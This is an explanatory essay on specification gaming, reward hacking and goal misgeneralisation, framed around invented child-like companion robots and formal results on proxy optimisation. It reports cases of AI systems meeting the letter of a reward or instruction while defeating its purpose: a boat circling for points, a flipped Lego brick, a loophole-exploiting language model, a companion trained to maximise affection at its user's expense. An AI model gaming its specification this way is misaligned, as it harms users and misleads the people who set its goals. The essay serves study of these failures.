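# When an AI system meets a request but misses its purpose: the case of the child-like companion

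## What does it mean to meet a request and miss its purpose?

A companion system is a chatbot, toy or robot that a firm sells or supplies for company and emotional attachment. A child-like companion is one that looks, speaks or behaves like a child, whatever the age of its user. Suppose a widower who lives alone orders one and describes what he wants only as "like a child". The maker builds a doll that chatters, asks why the sky is blue, reaches for his hand, and cries at three in the morning. The maker can claim to have filled the order, since small children do cry at night, but the widower has stopped sleeping.

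AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems come to do harm that nobody asked for, has a vocabulary for cases like this. Most of it depends on distinguishing three things. The first is the intended goal, which is what the person making a request wants to happen, including conditions they never state. The widower wanted company he could live with, and it didn't occur to him to mention sleep. The second is the specification, which is whatever someone gives the system to express that goal, whether an instruction, a script, a rule, a reward, a success measure, or a persona prompt (text telling a chatbot what character, or persona, to play). Here the specification was three words long. The third is what the system actually does.

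Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew this distinction in 2018, using the terms ideal, design and revealed specification. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call the three wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that carries a mug. The designer's wish is for the robot to deliver the mug on time without breaking it or anything else. The blueprint is a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The behaviour is what the robot does when it runs. The formula, as described, already falls short of the wish because it doesn't penalise the robot for cracking the mug in its own grip. A bad result caused by a specification that omits or misstates part of the intended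 goal is a value specification failure.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a literal specification without achieving the intended goal. This definition follows *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had by then collected around 60 examples. Two of these are cited often in the literature. Both are old by the standards of the field and involve small programs in simulated worlds, which are very different from a modern chatbot.

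In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues set out to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions more or less at random, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Rewarding only finished stacks taught the agent nothing, because an arm moving at random practically never stacks two bricks. So the researchers added partial rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the finished stack. To let a computer check for a grasp, they counted the brick as grasped when it was at least three centimetres above the table, reasoning that it could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

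The height of a brick depends on which point you measure, and in one version of the task the researchers picked the wrong one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, they measured the bottom face. Turning a brick upside down puts its bottom face well clear of the table without any lifting, so the agent learned to flip the brick and collect the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are so obvious that a person would have to make an effort to think of them.

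The flip is famous, but Popov and colleagues give it only one clause in a list of problems they had while designing the reward. Another agent on the list held on to its brick and did not stack it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. The researchers fixed these problems, and the final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

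The boat example is a year older, and OpenAI described it first-hand in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company was training an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game that most people understand to be about finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon off the course where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

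The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal. Proxies are hard to avoid because training requires something that can be counted, and for a companion system the natural thing to count is minutes of conversation. Specification gaming that exploits a reward or score is called reward hacking, and the boat and the brick are both examples. Social reward hacking, the kind that matters most for companions, means using social and emotional cues to raise a system's measured success while harming the user's longer-term interests.

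Krakovna and colleagues blame such results on the misspecified task, not on the learning algorithm. They compare the flipped brick to Move 37, which astonished Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. No one expected either solution, and only the intended goal makes Move 37 a triumph and the flipped brick a cheat. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way of telling such solutions apart. Animals can also meet a request and miss its purpose. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing in litter. The dolphin hid the litter in a corner and tore off small pieces to earn more fish.

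The crying doll fits the definition of specification gaming, since it meets the letter of the order and defeats the purpose. But the word "gaming" suggests a search for loopholes, and the doll did not search for one. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the list of cases that Victoria Krakovna began in 2018, also reserves the term, which it describes as "somewhat vague", for behaviour that is clearly a hack. Value specification failure is the safer name for what happened to the widower, because it implies nothing about how the system arrived at the bad result.

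### Failures that look similar

Literal instruction-following means doing what the words of an instruction say while ignoring what an ordinary listener would know the speaker meant. The racing boat had only points, so it had no instruction to take literally. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives a clear example with language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researchers told each model to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some". Handing over one ring complies with the words, but no ordinary listener would take "some" to mean one. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. It had not misunderstood, because when asked separately what the user wanted, it correctly answered "more than one" every time. But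 the researchers had given it a goal that conflicted with the user's, so the result tells us little about a system with no such conflict. The doll's maker was given a request that lacked the condition "and let me sleep". Whether the maker was being literal depends on how evident that condition was, and most people would call it fairly evident.

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with gaming from the outside, but here the reward is correct and the system still learns the wrong goal from it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it shared its world with an expert that already knew the order, and following the expert worked very well. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The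 agent followed that too, skilfully avoiding obstacles, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It had never been rewarded for following itself, but throughout training, following the expert had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in order.

The definition requires the system to act with skill. When the researchers turned the same agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues class that as a loss of capability, with no wrong goal involved. Plain errors, such as a microphone that garbles speech, a motor that jams or an arithmetic slip, belong in the same category.

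A broken vase alone is not enough to tell whether a robot's instructions were incomplete or the robot met an object it could not handle. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, imagine a robot that breaks a vase because its instructions covered only the box it had to move. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because its training never included one and it did not know that vases are fragile.

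### A test

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether perfect execution of the specification would still have produced the bad result. If so, the specification is at fault. Otherwise, the specification may be fine, and the next step is to examine what the system learned, what input it received, or what it was able to do.

Leike and colleagues built a formal version of this into their experiments. Each of their worlds is a small grid of cells with two scores. The agent sees one of them, the reward *R*. The other, *R\**, stays hidden and records what the designers actually want. Where *R* and *R\** are identical, they call any failure a robustness problem. Where they differ, it is a specification problem. One of the grids is a miniature of the boat race. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score counts clockwise movement around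 the track minus anticlockwise movement. Stepping on and off one tile earns as many points as sailing laps, and gets nowhere. (Language models can fall into the same trap. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, watched GPT-5-mini settle into a loop between two cells of this grid, though their prompt had not told it that the aim was to complete laps.)

Three invented companions illustrate the question. In the case of the widower's doll, a doll that perfectly met the request to be "like a child" would cry at night. A worse-made doll that couldn't cry would have suited him better. The answer is therefore yes, and the doll's failure is one of value specification.

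Suppose a companion's makers trained it to fall silent whenever the user wanted to rest, with a reward that tracked exactly that. In every training session, the user happened to switch off the lamp first, so the companion learned to fall silent when the lamp goes off. When its new owner naps in the afternoon sun without switching off a lamp, the companion keeps talking. This failure is goal misgeneralisation, because perfect execution of the reward would have meant silence.

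Suppose an owner says "stop singing", but a poor microphone picks it up as "start singing". The answer is again no, this time because of an error in the input.

The answers matter because they call for different repairs. The doll needs a better instruction. The napper's companion needs more varied training, which fixed some of the cases that Shah and colleagues studied. The singing companion needs a new microphone, and rewording its instructions won't help.

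The word "produced" leaves the test unclear when a specification allows a bad result but doesn't require it. A perfect player of CoastRunners for points would circle the lagoon for ever, because circling scores higher than any normal run of the course can. But a perfect executor of a rule about the height of the brick's bottom face might either flip the brick or lift it, since both satisfy the rule equally well. It seems best to count such cases as a yes if the bad result would have earned full marks under the specification.

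A harder problem is that people often do not know what the specification demanded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It nevertheless gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. That could be goal misgeneralisation, because the raters may have seen few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" and the intended goal produced the same behaviour in training. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they might well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the model met its specification. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur together, when a system receives an imperfect goal and then generalises badly from it.

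A commercial companion's specification may be spread across several places. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main one. A chatbot companion can have a persona prompt from the firm that sells it, an underlying model that another firm trained on human ratings, and a filter that blocks certain topics. Suppose the prompt specifies an affectionate six-year-old, the raters favoured cheerful replies, and the filter blocks all talk of death. An old woman mentions her husband's funeral, and the companion asks whether she would like to play a game. This is an execution failure if only the persona prompt counts as the specification, since an affectionate child would have responded to her sadness. If all three layers count, the companion flawlessly executed a specification that nobody ever wrote down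 or read as a whole. Anyone who applies the test to a real product has to say which layers they are counting.

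## What does a request for a child-like companion leave unsaid?

The widower who ordered a doll "like a child" could have meant at least eight things. Children play, ask questions, give affection freely and trust what adults tell them. They also depend on others for nearly everything, make a lot of noise, do most tasks badly, and grow up. He was probably picturing the first few, but his words cover all of them, and the maker could not tell from the order which ones he wanted.

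A maker also can't easily choose the charming traits and leave out the rest, because one design feature can suggest several traits at once. Many companion robots have the large eyes, round face and oversized head of an infant, which psychologists call baby schema. According to *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on robots and deception, these features may lead people with dementia to see a robot as vulnerable or dependent and to feel responsible for it. If so, a maker who wanted only a sweet face has also made the owner feel responsible for the robot. The review raises the possibility that this is a dark pattern, a design that works against its user, because the feeling may override any understanding that the robot is a machine.

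*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) cites earlier findings that people rate robots with more baby-like features as both cuter and more trustworthy. Looking like a baby is a strange reason to be trusted, and the added trust isn't obviously good if the owner then believes what the robot says about medicines.

Even the "unskilled" sense of "child-like" could reasonably appeal to a product team. *Co-Robots as Care Robots* (2020) describes a person who ended up treating the care robot Lio as if it were a child, and suggests that a childlike look might make users more patient when a robot fails at a task, though this is a guess from very little evidence. An owner who had relied on the robot for a reminder might not want an unskilled one, particularly if users' patience meant that nobody reported the fault.

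What the request leaves out also depends on who is asking. A lonely older adult may want someone to fuss over, within the limits of their own strength. Hyodol, a South Korean doll that resembles a grandchild, is made for such people. A bereaved parent may want a reminder of one particular child, or may find any resemblance unbearable. A parent buying for a son or daughter wants the child to be amused and safe, and still keen to play with other children. A product team may use "child-like" only to describe the tone of voice of a companion that other people will live with.

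### Like a child, or for a child

A companion like a child and a companion for a child are different requests. In the first case, the user plays the adult, and much of the appeal is being needed. In the second, the user needs looking after, so the system has to be steady, truthful, and able to fetch a parent, as a responsible adult would be. It doesn't need a child's voice for this and could instead play a character such as a wise old tortoise. Some toys combine the two and offer a six-year-old a playmate who is also "six", which leaves no adult in the conversation unless a real one is present.

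The two requests carry different unstated conditions. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of children's robot companions, reports that participants repeatedly described dependence on a company's servers as a preventable failure. It recommends that basic conversation, stored memories and play keep working without those servers, and the widower would surely agree. The study also recommends dashboards that show parents how often a child talks to the robot and what language of attachment the child uses. This seems sensible for a seven-year-old, but for a man of eighty it would mean that someone else, perhaps his daughter, could monitor his attachment to the doll.

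Closeness is ambiguous in the same way. In *Exploring Children's Preferences for Taking Care of a Social Robot* (2022), a very small study, children in a condition centred on connection felt closer to the robot than children in one centred on utility, scoring 4 versus 2.6 on a measure that uses overlapping circles. They also felt more strongly that they were becoming friends with it. A parent who asked for a toy their child would love might see those scores as success, or might start to wonder how close they want their child to feel to it.

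### Seven literal deliveries

One kind of request needs no weighing of conditions: a maker must refuse to produce a sexualised child-like character whatever the request says.

The table below illustrates the rest with invented cases. Each describes a companion that fully reproduces a trait real children have, or one people like to think they have.

| Literal delivery | Unstated condition it breaks | Who bears the cost |
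|---|---|---|
| It needs constant care | Its needs must fit the owner's sleep, strength and money | The owner, then whichever relative takes over |
| It never matures | The user must be able to move on from it | A bereaved parent who stays fixed at one moment of the past |
| It grows up | It must remain the companion the owner chose | An older adult who loses the small child they had grown used to |
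| It protests when left | The owner must feel free to go out | The owner who stays at home, and the friends who see less of them |
| It believes everything it is told | It must not go along with a dangerous mistake | A person with dementia who insists they haven't taken today's tablets |
| It loves without limit | Its affection must leave room for other people | A child who comes to find other children hard work |
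| It is as helpless as a toddler | It must cope when something serious happens | An owner who falls and asks it to ring for help |

The maker could not fill in the middle column by thinking harder about children. On ageing, for example, a companion that stays six for ever might comfort the widower and trap a grieving mother, and one that grows up might do the reverse. The maker would need to know the particular person to choose, and even that person may not know which is better until they have lived with the companion for a while.

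Several of the conditions are also matters of degree. The widower might like his doll to look a little sorry when he puts his coat on. If it wails, he won't leave, and if it shows nothing, he may wonder why he bought it. He wants an amount of protest somewhere between the two, but he has never had to specify how much.

The people in the last column, who are harmed when a condition is missing, often had no part in the request. A family orders a companion for a grandmother with dementia, a parent orders one for a child, and a product team writes a brief for thousands of strangers. The people affected could often have named the missing condition if anyone had asked them.

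### The old trouble with wishes

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the wish ruined him because his food turned to gold too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the legend to name the central difficulty of giving a machine an objective. In an article by Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, he describes a robot that pursues its objective brilliantly but destructively because the objective is wrong. In Conn's own example, someone asks a household robot for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the cat.

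Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), linked magic to automation much earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that many tales assume that magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to tell him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as a consolation.

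Wiener thought the same thing would happen outside fairy tales, wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot stop in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is what they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". Four years later, he wrote that people must ask the right questions of an "inexorable machine" in advance (reproduced in The Marginalian, 2019).

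A doll that cries at night does not look inexorable, since it presumably has a switch, but a switch helps only if the owner knows when to use it. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines at any time in those six months, but he lacked the information that would have made him do it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles may be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. A user would notice some of the failures in the table on the first night, but a person who goes out slightly less each month may take a long time to notice.

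### The outcome pump

Wiener told people to make sure of the purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that no short statement of the purpose is enough for a sufficiently powerful wish-granter. He used the example of an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind. It contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until some outcome survives, and the user can set the probability of a reset for each outcome.

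If an outcome *x* ordinarily has probability *p*(*x*), and the pump resets it with probability *r*(*x*), its final probability is proportional to *p*(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*)). For example, if the pump resets 99 per cent of heads and 1 per cent of tails when a fair coin is tossed, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

Now your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't reach her. You have the pump, but it doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way from the centre. The pump also has a regret button and avoids any future in which you press it. You reach for the button, but a burning beam falls and kills you before you can press it.

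You might try again and rule out explosions. This time she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You could rule that out too, but Yudkowsky argues that each new clause records one judgement about one path, and there are far too many paths. You wanted your mother to live, to be healthy, and not to be terrified for the rest of her life, and you had a rough sense of what you would give up for this (the family dog, perhaps, but not a stranger). The clauses come from these wishes and judgements, not from a list in your head, and the pump has none of them. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture all such judgements, but not a short one. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The web essay *value is complex and fragile* makes the same argument with a cake recipe, which would have to forbid squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas, and would still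 be far from complete.

The widower's order can easily get into this state, with each reasonable clause fixing the previous night's trouble and causing another. If the order says "quiet from ten until seven", the doll stays silent when he falls at two in the morning and shouts for it to ring his daughter. If "unless he speaks to it" is then added, the doll wakes him with a cheerful reply whenever he talks in his sleep.

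### How short is too short?

A short list of conditions can be enough for a weak device. If a doll has twelve recorded phrases, its maker can listen to all twelve and delete the bad ones. Yudkowsky exempts this case when he sets apart genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A doll that runs on a language model is harder to classify. It resembles the pump because it can produce more sentences than anyone could check, but it lacks the pump's power over physical things such as gas mains.

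The parable also depends on how strongly the pump favours distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firefighters carry someone like your mother 50 metres clear in one such fire in ten, while an explosion throws her 100 metres in one in ten million. Without the pump, the rescue is a million times as likely as the explosion. If the pump is twice as likely to keep a future in which she ends up twice as far away, the rescue is still 500,000 times as likely. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the pump favours the extra 50 metres by a factor of more than a million. Yudkowsky says only that a reset becomes less likely as the distance grows. His disaster therefore requires a pump that favours distance very strongly, and a weaker setting would mostly lead to firefighters rescuing her.

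The original wish is still unsafe. People who die in fires also leave the building, when someone carries out the body, and that outcome is not rare. Even with a gentle pump, the wish has to include the word "alive". Judging by the numbers, a short list of conditions can cover much of what the wisher wants when the device stays close to the ordinary course of events, because ordinary events satisfy many of the conditions the list omits. The list has to be longer as the device departs further from that course.

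Yudkowsky's conclusion that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria of judgement also seems too strong, at least for everyday requests. A firefighter can rescue your mother from a burning building even if the two of you disagree about religion, politics and how much the dog's life matters, because you agree on enough for the rescue.

### The listener who already knows

The firefighter example is the best reply to the whole argument, because people make incomplete requests all the time and mostly get what they wanted. If you shout "Get my mother out!" to a passer-by, you leave out every condition that the pump's user left out, yet the passer-by won't think of blowing up the house. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, but takes it to show that the wish sounds safer than it is, because we never consider the plans that we would find appalling. One could equally say that the wish is fine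 and the mistake was giving it to the pump instead of a person.

A good listener also notices when a request should not be taken literally. Russell told Conn that what we ask for is evidence of what we want, "not ground truth". His ideal robot would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives, and then offered him a magic word to use on a few chosen objects. At the doll factory, it would also have asked the widower about nights.

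Relying on this shared background has two difficulties. The first is that it helps only if somebody uses it. The maker of the widower's doll was presumably human and knew all about sleep, but still shipped it. The second is that a system can understand what people value without valuing it too. Yudkowsky drew a similar line in May 2024, in a note he added to his essay to correct a common misreading. He wrote that the essay was about how much one would have to get a superintelligent machine to value, and that he had never meant such a machine would fail to understand human values. The passer-by understands that you want your mother alive and wants it too, but Llama-3.1-70B had only the understanding when it handed over its single gold ring.

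The other difficulty is specific to companions. Nobody has grown old with an artificial child, so asker and listener may have no shared background for deciding whether it should age, how much it should mind being left, or what should happen to it when its owner dies. They do share an idea of what a good rescue looks like, because people have long pulled each other out of fires. For a long time, only fiction writers had to work through the questions about artificial children in any detail.

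### Two stories

In Brian Aldiss's *Supertoys Last All Summer Long*, a short story from the late 1960s, Monica Swinton lives in a crowded future where couples need permission to have a baby. While she and her husband Henry wait for it, they have David, a three-year-old who, the reader slowly learns, is artificial. In a filmed recollection for the Web of Stories archive, Aldiss described David as a machine programmed to think of himself as a small boy. He therefore wants what a small boy wants. He fills his desk with crayoned letters telling his mother that he loves her, but can't finish any of them. Monica "had tried to love him", and she bursts into tears when she finds the letters.

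That same day the Swintons win the right to conceive. They agree that David's "verbal communication center" is giving trouble and that he will probably have to go back to the factory. Even if it is faulty, and a repaired David could have finished a letter and made his mother understand him, the repair would not have changed his position once a baby was on the way. As a stopgap for a childless couple, he needed to be easy to give up, and a convincing three-year-old who adores his mother is very hard to give up decently. Hooley, in *What's Past is Prologue*, points out that whether David is sentient makes no difference to the household, since he affects it just as a troubled child would. Henry, whose company makes artificial people, did not foresee this when he gave his wife the experience of having a child.

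In Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), the Swintons' son is in suspended animation when Monica Swinton activates a procedure that makes David, a robot child, love her permanently. The son recovers and comes home, and Monica eventually abandons David in a forest. He goes on loving her, and until his power runs out he pleads with a statue of a fairy to make him a real boy. The procedure worked as promised, but it had no provision for a change in the family's circumstances.

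In Isaac Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed", a company places a robot named Tony with Claire Belmont for three weeks while her husband is away, to find out whether people will accept robots in the home. Blaha (2019), in *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov*, dates the story to 1951. Tony looks like a handsome man rather than a child, but the story is relevant here because he is such a good listener. Asimov's robots obey built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people and requires them to protect people from harm. Blaha notes that many of the plots depend on increasingly sophisticated interpretations of the word "harm". According to the *Satisfaction Guaranteed* page on the fan site TV Tropes, Tony's programming requires him to treat Claire's crippling self-doubt.

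He redecorates the house, changes her hair and clothes, and arranges to kiss her in view of the neighbours whose opinion she dreads. The housekeeping request included none of this, but he does it because he interprets her needs generously. Claire gains the confidence she lacked, falls in love with him, and is miserable when he goes back to the laboratory. The company decides that its next models must not appear to fall in love with women. Susan Calvin, its robot psychologist, doesn't think this will solve the problem, because women may fall in love with the robots anyway.

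## Why can an omitted condition make the result worse than no optimisation at all?

The widower's doll had no goal when it cried at night. An omitted condition becomes more dangerous when a maker trains a companion to raise a score, because the companion and its user both have limited time. The companion can often raise its score by taking time from something the score doesn't count.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that employees with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the same result applies to AI systems trained on a reward.

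### Ten units of effort

Suppose a companion has 10 units of effort a day to split between seeking its user's affection (*x*), encouraging him to see other people (*y*) and leaving him in peace (*z*). His welfare is √*x* + √*y* + √*z*. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of an activity adds less than the one before. The first unit of peace adds 1 to his welfare, but the tenth adds only 0.16. The maker finds outside contact and peace hard to measure, so it trains the companion on √*x* alone.

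Before training, the companion puts 1 unit of effort into affection and 4.5 into each of the other two. Training then moves effort equally from those two into affection.

| Affection, contact, peace | Proxy | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4.5, 4.5 (untrained) | 1.00 | 5.24 |
| 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 1.83 | 5.48 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. Welfare rises at first, peaks at the even split, and drops below its starting level once more than about 6.2 units go to affection. The last stretch has the worst trade-off, adding 0.33 to the proxy but lowering the man's welfare by 1.67, which leaves him worse off than he would have been with the untrained companion.

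The man's welfare rose at first only because affection was what he had least of. At the start, a little more affection was worth about twice as much to him as a little more contact or peace. A maker who ran a short trial would have seen the proxy and his welfare rise together, and might have wrongly concluded that the proxy was safe. For a user whose companion started at (5, 2.5, 2.5), the same training would reduce welfare from the first step, but a trial that recruited only people short of affection would not reveal this.

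### The missing-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint limits which states are possible. It tightens as any attribute increases, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The machine maximises the proxy, and nobody ever revises it.

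Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, as happens at (10, 0, 0).

The second theorem gives two further conditions under which full pursuit of the proxy will leave the person at or below a chosen level of utility, however low. The first is that, for any level of utility, the set of possible states worth at least that much is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, like those in the example, are a typical reason. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The lower the chosen level of utility, the further the attribute must be able to fall.

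The effort example lacks this last condition. The companion can't put less than zero effort into outside contact, so welfare never drops below 3.16. Suppose the companion can also pick quarrels with the man's friends, pushing contact below zero. Each unit below zero frees another unit of the man's day for affection and directly lowers his welfare by one unit. At (15, −5, 0), the proxy is 3.87 and his welfare is −1.13. Welfare can now fall without limit, because the loss from quarrels grows steadily while √*x* grows ever more slowly.

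Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. They present this as a case that meets the theorem's conditions, but as written, utility can't fall without limit, because pushing diversity below zero makes its square larger and so leaves no extra room for revenue. If the proxy is the plain sum of revenue and engagement, the system settles at a total utility of about 14.1, a real but limited loss from the best possible 20.

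For a real companion, then, the harm depends largely on how far the omitted thing can fall. A user whose companion stops suggesting walks only misses some walks, but if it leaves him without friends or sleep, perhaps no amount of affection could make up for the loss.

A third theorem explains the early gains. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most to the person relative to the resources they use up, and the machine wastes nothing, then every rise in the proxy also raises utility within some region around the starting point. Designers who measure what their users most lack should therefore expect a successful first trial. But the theorem doesn't specify how large the region is, and the proxy keeps rising after the system has left it.

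### Nothing missing, but the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that listing everything that matters isn't enough to solve the problem. They study proxies that rise with every attribute the person cares about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example of a restaurant system, the attributes are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One such proxy reaches its maximum when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

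The companion can fail in the same way. Suppose its maker counts all three quantities but awards two points for each unit of affection and one point for each unit of contact or peace. The highest score is still at (10, 0, 0), because every unit moved into affection gains a point. A formula with diminishing returns does better. If the maker keeps the square roots and doubles the weight on affection, the highest score is at (6.67, 1.67, 1.67), but welfare there is 5.16, still slightly below that of the untrained companion.

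In general, Cross and colleagues look at the frontier, meaning the states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the person values some state on the frontier very little, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still leads to that state. Cross and colleagues are clear that this result does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. Their theorem also shows that a machine with such a proxy at least ends up on the frontier, so it doesn't just waste resources.

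### When does a proxy count as hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how a system behaves. Write *J*₁(π) for the value of policy π under the true reward and *J*₂(π) for its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

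*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the actual result worse. One such pair is enough, such as (8, 1, 1) and the even split in the effort example.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy rewards the robot only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy covers the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse result above a better one, even though the kitchen is missing. Leaving things out is safe in this example as long as everything left out matters no more, in total, than any single thing included.

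This safety depends on the robot having to clean each room either every day or never. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, every day, scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day and each of the other rooms on 40 per cent of days scores only 0.8 on the proxy but 1.8 on the true reward, so the two rewards are now hackable.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It covers any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that some policy in the set can have all its probabilities adjusted slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy outside these two cases.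 *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result, which fails in the degenerate case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy leads to each situation and action) all lie on one line.

A doll with a few fixed routines is like the finite list, while a chatbot that picks each word using adjustable probabilities is closer to the open region. Even for the doll, the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists. The maker may have chosen a different one.

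The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It treats both directions of disagreement between the two rewards alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable if some bizarre way of neglecting the dishes happened to solve climate change, even though the robot is unlikely to discover it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot tell whether the trained policy will do good or harm just from knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable.

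### Good under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical definition. Designers usually choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking something that correlates with the goal. The paper therefore counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

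One test is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps to a motorway, which let the traffic already on it flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true score was about 25 times as bad as under the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so ordinary traffic would not have revealed the flaw.

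The companion's proxy passes the same check. Suppose its ordinary behaviour varies between half a unit and three units of affection, with the rest split equally. Over that range, welfare rises and falls with the proxy. A designer with years of such records would find a strong correlation but couldn't tell from them what happens at 8 units. Unlike the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this definition also allows some overshoot. At (5, 2.5, 2.5), the companion has gone past the best split, but welfare is 5.40, still above the starting level, so it isn't yet hacking.

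Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a designer can count on. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's pattern of situations and actions has moved from the old one. With gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)).

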